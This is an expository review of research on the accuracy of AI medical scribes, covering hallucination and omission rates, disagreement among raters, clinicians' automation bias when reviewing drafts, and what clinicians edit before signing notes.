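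Neither instruction produces the true error rate. Under the lenient instruction, many of the verified errors hardly matter to patients. For example, 88.5% of the candidates that concerned text under the wrong heading were verified, compared with 4.3% for the strict panel. But the strict panel dismissed errors that matter. The clinicians reviewed 13 of its rejected candidates and graded 11 as critical. The panel had rejected 1,697 candidates that it rated as important, nearly three times as many as it verified in total. The strict panel's 31.3% is therefore best read as a minimum for these notes, and the lenient result as the share with something that a careful colleague would tidy up.

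Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from a company that makes scribes. In its experiment, the flagged rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% on the same notes once reasonable clinical inferences no longer counted as hallucinations. For example, if a patient describes a runny nose and sneezing every spring and the draft lists "seasonal allergies", whether that counts as a hallucination depends on the reviewer's rule.

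The reviewing standard also affects which errors look most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in the census but between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits. The strict panel accepted 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. Reviewers can check whether a statement appears in the transcript, but they need judgement to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note. (Automated checkers also perform poorly on omissions, according to a companion study.) The panel also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note, even where a reader would be unlikely to look. This rule accounted for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined.

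The audit with the highest share of omissions, 86.3% of errors, used a method well suited to finding them. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, two clinical experts listed the key facts that a note on each of 14 simulated visits should contain, and the researchers scored ChatGPT's notes against the lists. Scoring this way catches any listed fact missing from a note but can miss invented details, which may not correspond to anything on the list.

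### From a rate per sentence to a rate per note

The 1.47% figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops note-writing software. They used the company's in-house platform for labelling errors, CREOLA, and ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare prompts. Nearly all of the 450 notes came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

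Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript and each sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). Of the 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information missing from the note. The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

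A clinician signs whole notes, so the rate per note matters more in practice. If each sentence has the same chance p of containing a hallucination, and an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, then the chance of at least one in a note of n sentences is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 40-sentence note has about a 55% chance (0.9853^40) of containing none, and so about a 45% chance of containing at least one. For a 10-sentence note, the chance of at least one is 14%. If we count only major hallucinations, which affected 0.65% of sentences, the chance for a 40-sentence note is 23%.

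Real errors are not fully independent. A recording with poor sound may produce several errors in one note, while the next note has none. At this rate, a 40-sentence note has 0.59 hallucinations on average, but if they always came in threes, only 20% of notes would have any. In the census, the 265 distinct errors averaged 0.47 per note. If they had been spread at random, about 37% of notes would have had at least one. The actual share was 31%, so clustering lowered it only moderately in that sample.

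A rate of 1.47% per sentence and a rate of 31% per note are closer than they look. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences, and the formula gives a 35% chance of at least one hallucination in a note of that length. The two studies counted different kinds of error under different rules, so the calculation doesn't confirm either result. But a hospital shouldn't conclude from "1.47%" that 98 or 99 notes in every 100 are free of hallucinations.

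The percentages also make omissions look rarer than they were. Transcripts contain far more sentences than notes, and much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the record. Notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one, although the omission percentage was only 2.3 times the hallucination percentage.

Error counts also differed greatly between prompts, which the averages don't show. When GPT-4 had to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, the doctors found 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine for an earlier prompt that asked for the note directly. Of the two best prompts, one produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues reached these results by repeatedly revising their prompts and testing them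 on the same small set of consultations. Results on new consultations would probably be somewhat worse, because part of the improvement may be specific to that set.

### Physicians' ratings of their own drafts

Simulated consultations are tidier than real ones. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied a scribe in ordinary use at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 volunteer physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported whether each draft left something out, made something up, wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation, or showed bias against a group of patients. They then rated the harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent harm).

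| Severity | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|
| 0 | Advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave |
| 1 | A mention of the patient's ability to use a computer |
| 2 | Results of an electrocardiogram reported as those of an echocardiogram |
| 3 | A false statement that the patient was taking methadone |
| 4 | An instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan |
| 5 | A false statement that the patient should continue the current metformin dose |

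Omissions affected 18% of the drafts, hallucinations 11.5%, mistaken inclusions 9.3% and bias 1.1%. About a third of the drafts had at least one error. In 19 of them, or 5.3%, a physician rated an error as 4 or 5. If the rated drafts were typical, the scribe produced about 400 such drafts for 31 physicians in two months.

The severity ratings depend heavily on who gave them. Each physician rated errors in their own patients' notes, and no second reviewer checked whether a false mention of methadone deserved a lower rating than a false instruction about aspirin. The published rates also leave out errors rated 0, so the invented advice on substance abuse doesn't count as a hallucination, although it could matter for billing.

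The true error rate was probably higher. Physicians compared the drafts with their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, not with a recording, so they couldn't notice that a remark was missing if they had forgotten it. Volunteers may also have been more favourable to the technology than their colleagues, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the project team asked for.

In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, close to the 18% here. Both methods tend to undercount, the census because its panel was strict and the other because memory is incomplete. The match may therefore be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement about omissions disappears when researchers use the same unit.

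### Errors in notes that clinicians write themselves

An error rate for scribes is little help in deciding whether to use them unless we know how often clinicians make mistakes. The census included no clinician-written notes. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. In one of their experiments, clinicians wrote notes from the same kind of transcripts that GPT-4 had used. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. However, writing from a transcript is an unusual task for a doctor, and it removes the advantage of having been in the room.

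*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* gives a better picture of ordinary practice. Its researchers filmed 49 visits with 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and compared the clinicians' notes with the transcripts. The notes left out most of the issues patients raised. Four notes had no concluding assessment and plan, and nine gave no date for a return visit. Nearly half contained information or observations that the researchers could not verify.

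An unverifiable statement in a clinician's note may still be true, because the clinician may have taken it from an earlier note or seen it without mentioning it. A strict audit would count the same statement in a scribe's note as a hallucination, since the scribe can't see the patient and often can't access the record. A fair comparison has to apply the same rule to both kinds of note, though even then the rule may favour one of them.

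Direct comparisons of human and AI notes have had mixed results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the vendor Suki's study of its own AI scribe, physicians and the scribe both wrote notes for 97 recorded visits. Reviewers gave the physicians' notes an average of 4.25 out of 5 and the scribe's 4.20, and reported hallucinations in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of the scribe's. Fox and colleagues also describe a test of eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers on five standard primary-care cases. Thirty reviewers, who did not know which notes were which, rated the human notes higher on every aspect of quality.

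The result was the reverse in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an outpatient clinic. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. Most of the scribe's lead came from thoroughness and organisation, while the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, at 4.83 against 4.67 out of 5. With only 18 pairs of notes, the accuracy difference could easily be chance. Still, hospitals could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this trial, depending on whether they care mainly about false statements or missing information.

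These studies can't settle whether machine errors do more harm than human ones. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, treat this as an open question. They note that software would not lose concentration as a person may, but it may record as fact a symptom that nobody mentioned. They also argue that overwork causes errors, so a scribe that makes mistakes might still make care safer if it leaves clinicians less exhausted.

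### Raters disagree about quality

Most of these comparisons use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which researchers developed for notes written by people. A reviewer scores a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent.

Accuracy is only one of the nine qualities scored, so a dangerous error may barely affect the total. A note with a tenfold overdose might score 3 out of 5 for accuracy and still total 43 out of 45. Suki's *One score nine dimensions zero signal*, a white paper from the company behind the 97-visit comparison, makes the same criticism. In the Veterans Affairs study, the notes averaged more than 4 out of 5 on every quality the researchers assessed except thoroughness, although nearly half contained statements that nobody could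 verify.

Reviewers also disagree about the scores. Walker, Wang and colleagues tested the PDQI-9 scale on emergency department notes, some written by human scribes (*The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, 2017). Some raters consistently gave lower scores than others, and the scale could not distinguish good notes from poor ones. Fox and colleagues report that the correlation between two ratings of the same note was 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

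Raters have agreed little better on machine-written text. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports a study in which doctors in training rated 31 summaries of telephone calls about heart-attack patients, with two raters per summary. Their scores matched exactly 62% of the time, but two people will often match by luck if most scores are 4 or 5. Weighted kappa accounts for this. It is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it averaged 0.19 in this study.

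Suki's comparison of 97 visits reported high agreement in three of five specialties and moderate to high agreement in the other two. It used a different statistic, which compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread expected from random scoring. That number can be high when both raters give nearly every note a 4 or a 5, even if they disagree about which notes are better. Suki says in its white paper that raters could not agree on what counts as a hallucination, and that even their accuracy ratings were unreliable. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality* quotes Suki calling on other vendors to publish how well their raters agree.

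Researchers also alter the scale, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* dropped the item on being up to date and redefined "synthesised". *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* used ten items, including freedom from hallucination and from bias, and reported an average of 36.2 out of 50 (72%). The scribe in the outpatient trial scored 93% on an eight-item version. The items and raters may explain as much of this difference as the software does.

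Asking about specific errors instead of overall quality doesn't fully solve the problem. Fox and colleagues cite a study from August 2026 in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. A hospital that wants to compare its scribe with its doctors therefore needs several reviewers for each note. They should apply the same written rules to every note, without knowing whether the software or a doctor wrote it.

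## Whether clinicians catch the errors when they review

An error in a draft does no harm if the clinician removes it before signing. In the few experiments that counted how many errors reviewers caught, the reviewers missed about half or more. None of those experiments tested the most relevant case, a doctor checking an AI scribe's draft of a visit she conducted.

### Noticing, comparing and correcting

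Suppose a patient says she takes 100 mg of sertraline, an antidepressant, and the draft says 50 mg. To correct the dose, the doctor has to notice that it needs checking, compare it with a source that has the right figure, and change the text. A review can go fairly well at each step and still miss many errors. In an invented example where doctors notice 80% of errors, have a good source for 80% of those, and fix 90% of the ones they confirm, they remove only 58% of all errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9).

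Errors are harder to notice in fluent text. Fifty milligrams is an ordinary dose of sertraline, so nothing about the sentence looks odd. In a hastily typed note, a garbled phrase often shows where the writer was rushed or unsure, but details invented by a language model read as smoothly as the rest of the text. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people trust a model more than they should, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

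Nothing in a draft marks a missing fact, so the doctor has to check the note against her own idea of what it should contain. Partial omissions, where a fact is missing from one place but still appears in another, may be even harder to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their census of scribe errors, found that about half of the critical details a scribe could plausibly get wrong appeared more than once in a complete note. In one test, they deleted an examination finding but left a mention of it in the conclusions. The examination section still read normally, and none of their automated checks detected the omission. A doctor skimming the note could easily miss it too.

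A doctor reviewing a draft needs something to compare it with. She may be able to check a sertraline dose against the record, but without a recording she has only her memory to check what the patient said about her chest pain. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the gap between visit and review was typically four hours, in which a busy GP may see ten more patients, some with similar complaints. The draft may also affect what she remembers, since she reads its confident account before trying to recall the visit herself. Nobody seems to have measured how much clinicians forget between a visit and the review of its note.

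Correcting the text is the easiest step, but it still takes time. A doctor who is running late may notice a doubtful sentence and leave it, because checking it would mean replaying the recording.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens all of these steps. It can lead people to miss a problem the software didn't flag, or to abandon a correct judgement because the software contradicts it. The bias is partly reasonable. If the last forty drafts were fine, a careful reading of the next one will probably find nothing, and the doctor has other work waiting. As software becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can therefore become harder to catch.

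Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, add that doctors are more likely to accept a draft quickly when it is well written. They also cite evidence that people learn information better by producing it than by only reviewing it, so a doctor who did not write a note may know its contents less well.

Clinicians have trouble noticing automation bias in themselves. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts it with fatigue, which people can usually feel.

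### Four planted errors in 18 patient messages

In a planted-error study, researchers put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues published one in 2025 on replies to patients' portal messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-written replies to 18 messages and edited each as they saw fit before "sending" it.

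Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four replies that contained errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and just one corrected all four.

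Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the reply and left the error in. A hospital that used editing as evidence of review would have counted those replies as properly checked.

The physicians' opinions of the tool were a poor guide to their performance. In a survey after the task, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. The researchers suggested that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts contained no error, and that overworked physicians may eagerly adopt any technology that might ease their workload.

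All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. It was also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are also too few to test whether omissions are harder to see than factual errors, though Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught both about equally often. The physicians also had the patient's message to read alongside the reply, which limits that comparison further.

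That message is also the main reason to be careful about applying the result to clinical notes. A physician could recognise the ketoacidosis from the information on the screen and ordinary medical knowledge. Much of the evidence for a scribe's note was spoken hours earlier, so the reviewer may have less to check the note against. However, a doctor reviewing her own note has met the patient, unlike the physicians in the experiment.

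The physicians in the experiment may also have read more or less carefully than they would at work. They knew that no patient would be hurt, which could have made them careless, but they also knew that they were taking part in a study, which could have made them more careful. Errors were fairly common in the experiment, at four in 18 drafts, whereas physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues reported a serious error in about one draft in 19. If rare errors make people less vigilant, doctors reviewing real notes would be less alert to serious mistakes than the physicians in this experiment.

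The two-thirds figure is therefore not an estimate for notes. The more general finding is that physicians often missed errors even with all the information they needed in front of them, so a better memory of the patient would not have helped.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

Researchers had studied the same weakness for years in clinical decision support, mostly by giving radiologists wrong advice about images. In the best-known recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

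| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the experiment measured the response to supposed AI advice, not to a working product.

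A later study addressed both problems. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that Lunit missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software.

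Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer fixations per second on those cases (0.44 compared with 0.47). This is consistent with a less thorough search, but the difference is much too small to explain the fall in sensitivity by itself.

The software's false alarms had no such effect. When Lunit marked healthy breasts as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% unaided. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms. The harm in this study came from areas the software left unmarked. The closest equivalent in a clinical note is an omission, because a missing symptom, like an unmarked image, gives the reader no reason to look again.

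The study is limited because the researchers deliberately included far more cases that Lunit got wrong than a screening clinic would see, and because everyone did the unaided reading first. Pesapane also mentions a study published a week later in which AI assistance brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Software that is right often enough can improve results overall even if its wrong advice can do serious harm.

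Other experiments found smaller effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in Milan, where researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists who used it. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. The shift was small enough to be plausible, so the experiment is more like reviewing a subtly wrong note than an absurd one.

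Two tests used language models. In one, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents chose the right next step for 84.0% of breast cases when ChatGPT-4 Turbo's text estimated cancer risk correctly, and for 67.3% when the text was deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents accounted for most of the drop.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of physicians trained in AI, held in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% for physicians shown error-free suggestions and 73.3% for those shown errors in three of six cases. If the whole difference came from those three cases, accuracy on them was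 about 23 percentage points lower.

### How far experience protects a reviewer

The senior doctors who sign most notes might do better than these averages suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the software. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infection diagnosis, found that wrong suggestions misled medical students most and did not mislead clinicians with 11 or more years of experience.

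However, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 0.016 but lowered that of the six most discriminating by 0.145. Experts can be harmed more because they have more correct judgements to abandon. Experience probably helps a doctor recognise an implausible statement, but doctors can't rely on it when the error is plausible or something is missing.

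Clinicians do not always defer to software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a screening trial of 54,991 women. When radiologists discussed a mammogram that only the software had flagged, they recalled the woman for more tests 4.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists may have trusted the software too little, since 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the software alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist.

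Automation bias may also depend less on automation than its name suggests. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which all the advice came from people but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Clinicians did worse when the advice was inaccurate, whichever label it had. Telling doctors that a draft is machine-written may therefore do little to protect them from its errors, because any plausible answer can sway them.

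### Reviewers with the source beside them

*Evaluating hospital course summarization*, by Small, Austrian, O'Donnell and their co-workers, shows the same effect in people who did not know who had written the text. The study used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 at New York University Langone Health. Each admission had two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a physician and one by a language model built into the hospital's record system. Ten residents spent ten minutes with a patient's record and then had three minutes to edit each account, without being told which was which. Senior hospital doctors then rated the results.

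The residents changed less of the model's text than of the physicians', but the edited model text still contained more invented statements. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small explains that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. Deference to a computer is unlikely to explain this result, because the residents did not know which accounts were machine-written, though they may have been able to guess from the style. Polished writing is a better explanation. The study doesn't show what share of the inventions the residents caught, because the model's drafts may have contained more to begin with. The three-minute limit was also tight, although some doctors probably spend less on a note.

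In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many omissions clinicians detect. Three clinicians reviewed summaries by Llama 3.3 70B alongside the source text, either a consultation transcript or a hospital stay record, and were asked to highlight important content that the summaries had left out. In 38 reviews without further help, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average and took 11.4 minutes per review. At that speed, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend nearly four hours checking the notes.

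This result applies more directly to clinical notes than the radiology experiments do. The clinicians also had an easier task than they would in a clinic, because they knew they were looking for omissions and did not have to rely on memory. But the figure of half depends partly on how the researchers defined an omission. They used GPT-5 to classify which missing sentences were important, with a human-written summary as a guide. When two clinicians labelled omissions in a separate sample of consultations, their agreement was only 0.72 (F1 score), so even a very careful reviewer would not have found everything on GPT-5's list.

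In other reviews in the study, software highlighted sentences in the summary that were probably unsupported. Clinicians edited the highlighted hallucinations about as often as the ones without highlights, a hint that noticing an error is not enough to get it corrected.

### What the treating clinician knows

One objection to this evidence is that the reviewers were not present at the visits. The physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues were, and they caught many mistakes. An outside reviewer without the recording might well have accepted some of those mistakes, such as the unplanned instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

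But nobody checked those drafts against a recording, so we can't tell whether the physicians found nearly all the errors or fewer than half. The physicians may also have read the drafts more carefully than usual because they had agreed to fill in a survey about errors.

Even clinicians who were present at a consultation can write incomplete or inaccurate notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used language models to compare 53 clinician-written notes on simulated consultations with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7. Missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all severities. Some of those facts may not have belonged in a concise note, and the clinicians were writing notes rather than reviewing them. Still, a clinician who leaves a fact out of her own note might not notice that it is missing from a draft.

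A detail that a clinician remembers correctly from the visit can also look the same in a note as one the clinician misremembers. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* describes a comparison of summaries of 100 hospital stays. The researchers noted that a physician may have information that never reached the notes, but may also make mistakes in reconstructing past events. If a doctor adds "patient declined a scan" to a draft, a later reader can't tell whether the patient did decline or the doctor misremembered.

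No published study seems to have planted errors in ambient scribes' notes and counted how many the treating clinicians corrected, an experiment that would settle the question. Raka and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no study had measured whether trainees catch the errors in notes they sign. They also wrote that, for doctors in general, the published evidence shows neither that reviewers are competent at the task nor that the review takes place.

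Simulated visits, proposed for training, could also test whether qualified doctors catch errors. A doctor would see actors playing patients while a scribe drafted the notes, and researchers would plant errors in the drafts before returning some within minutes and others at the end of the day. If doctors caught most errors in the drafts returned within minutes but far fewer in the later ones, hospitals would have a good reason to insist on prompt review. If they missed just as many in both, the problem would lie in how they read drafts, and a fresh memory of the visit would not solve it.

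## What clinicians change in drafts and whether the note improves

A health system that stores both the draft and the signed note can see what clinicians changed, but not which errors they missed. Much of the research comparing the two comes from the University of California, Irvine, whose outpatient clinics began testing two commercial ambient scribes in late 2023. In 2026 its researchers published several comparisons and interviews in which clinicians explained their edits. The notes date from 2023 to 2025, so drafts from the newest scribes may need different corrections.

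### How much of a draft survives

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which Irvine clinicians edited most drafts before signing, most heavily in the assessment and plan. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, the vendor counted the words that physicians added, deleted or replaced in 960 notes. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians left 14.9% of these notes untouched and changed 9.0% of the words in the median note. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

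These percentages are a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the drafts. Correcting a dose changes one word, far fewer than rewriting a paragraph in the doctor's usual style. An unedited note may also have needed no correction, since the physicians in this pilot reported no error in about two thirds of the drafts they rated.

A clinician who never changes a draft is a clearer warning sign. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the everyday and clinical terms in 71,173 drafted sections with those in the final versions. Of the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections each, four had no measured change in any section. Another 28 changed so much that they had probably restructured whole drafts. The remaining 175 left about one section in 18 unchanged. The four clinicians' notes entered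 the record almost as the software wrote them, though we can't tell from the data whether they read the drafts first.

Clinicians can also reject whole sections of a draft. At Irvine, the scribes draft up to four sections (history of present illness, physical exam, results, and assessment and plan), and clinicians choose which to insert into the note. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, started with 98,331 drafted sections and found no final text for 32,034 of them, about a third. Some of these gaps may be faults in the data, but many are probably drafts that clinicians chose not to use. The interviews support this, since some clinicians used only the sections they considered reliable. A study of edited text alone leaves out these rejections, which are the most drastic corrections a clinician can make.

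Discarded sections may also explain why two studies disagree about whether clinicians shorten drafts. Cho and colleagues found 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer clinical terms in the final text than in the scribe's draft. Zhou and colleagues analyzed only sections that had some final text, and found that the average length rose slightly, from 205 words to 210. Cho's dataset has 6,832 results sections and Zhou's only 2,873, so Cho's probably includes many sections that clinicians discarded. If so, most of the apparent shortening comes from discarded sections, and clinicians did not much shorten the ones they kept.

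The section clinicians edit most depends on whether researchers count deletions or additions. Cho and colleagues found that clinicians removed about 19 everyday terms per section from the history, compared with 13 from the assessment and plan. They added nine clinical terms per section to the assessment and plan, compared with five to the history. Doctors may say little of their assessment aloud, which would fit this pattern.

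### Most edits concern facts

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Eight coders sorted 713 edits by content, and an edit could fall into several categories.

| What the edit changed | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | Deleting "EEG not done" |
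| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" becomes "cramping at night" |
| Medicines | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump" twice a day becomes "Keppra 500 mg" twice a day |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Adding an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% | Adding "lives with spouse" |
| Names and personal details | 8.8% | Correcting a misspelled name |
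| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% | "Pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "Right arm" becomes "R arm" |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" |
| Politeness | 3.1% | Adding that it was a pleasure to see the patient |

Clinicians thus mostly changed clinical content and much less often polished the style. The percentages don't show how often drafts need each kind of change, because the researchers chose only notes that contained edits. The coders also agreed only moderately on the categories (kappa = 0.57).

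Several edits would change a patient's care. One clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, with a suspected drug rash after a blood test for the disease came back negative. Others corrected the side of the body or the joint involved, or changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. Specialists often added detail to general descriptions. A hand surgeon, for example, added measurements for individual fingers and named the two that needed an operation.

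The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the edit was right. The change from a hospital stay to an emergency visit may have corrected the scribe's mistake, or the clinician may have misremembered. Even a change of wording can be hard to classify. The researchers cite "a disintegrating disc" becoming "a bulging disc" as an example of replacing a lay description with a medical term, but these could be two different findings.

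### Clinical, legal and billing reasons

Comparing texts can't show why a clinician made a change, so the Irvine team also interviewed 30 clinicians in January and February 2026. All used a scribe made by the American company Abridge, and the interviewers showed them examples of real edits. Most had used the scribe for more than 50 visits, so the interviews provide little evidence about clinicians who tried it and stopped. Two of the interviewees also co-wrote the study.

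Seventeen of the 30 told Guo and colleagues that they edited to keep the record accurate. Some of the errors came from other people in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders that took place when a nurse came in to ask about a different patient. These errors are hard for an outsider to spot because someone in the room did say the words.

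Twenty-five clinicians said they added the detail their specialty needs. Primary care doctors often put back the symptoms a patient had denied, which help rule out a diagnosis. A specialist described drafts that linked a medicine for overactive bladder to urinary infections, which made a sensible prescription look inappropriate.

Legal and billing requirements also came up in 25 interviews. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" rather than "it's not lupus", for protection if the diagnosis later proved wrong. Another complained that the scribe turned a spoken "possibly" into a definite statement. Putting "possibly" back also makes the note more cautious, but unlike the lupus edit, it restores what the doctor said.

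Edits made for billing mostly add text. An oncologist had to list far more detail about a patient's consent than anyone would naturally say in the conversation. A neurosurgeon made sure the history stated how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient had tried, because insurers require this before approving surgery. Another clinician recorded treatments that the patient and doctor had discussed but not chosen, because the time spent discussing them counts towards the bill.

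Text that clinicians add for insurers can be true and still make the note harder to use, because the next doctor has to search through it to find the plan. It can also be false, and the signed note usually doesn't show whether it is. A study that counts every addition as a corrected omission would therefore overstate how much the scribe left out.

Three interviewees wanted to tell the software what to change instead of typing every correction themselves. This could save effort when a whole section needs restructuring, but it has the usual risks of letting a model rewrite text that a clinician has already checked.

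### Doubt and stigma in edited notes

The clinicians' remarks about certainty suggest that editing makes notes more tentative. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, using 62,811 pairs of sections and a list of 536 hedging terms such as "likely" and "maybe". The wording that clinicians changed contained 6,990 hedging terms before editing and 10,381 after. Clinicians added hedging to this wording in 4,803 sections where it had none, and removed all hedging from it in 3,135.

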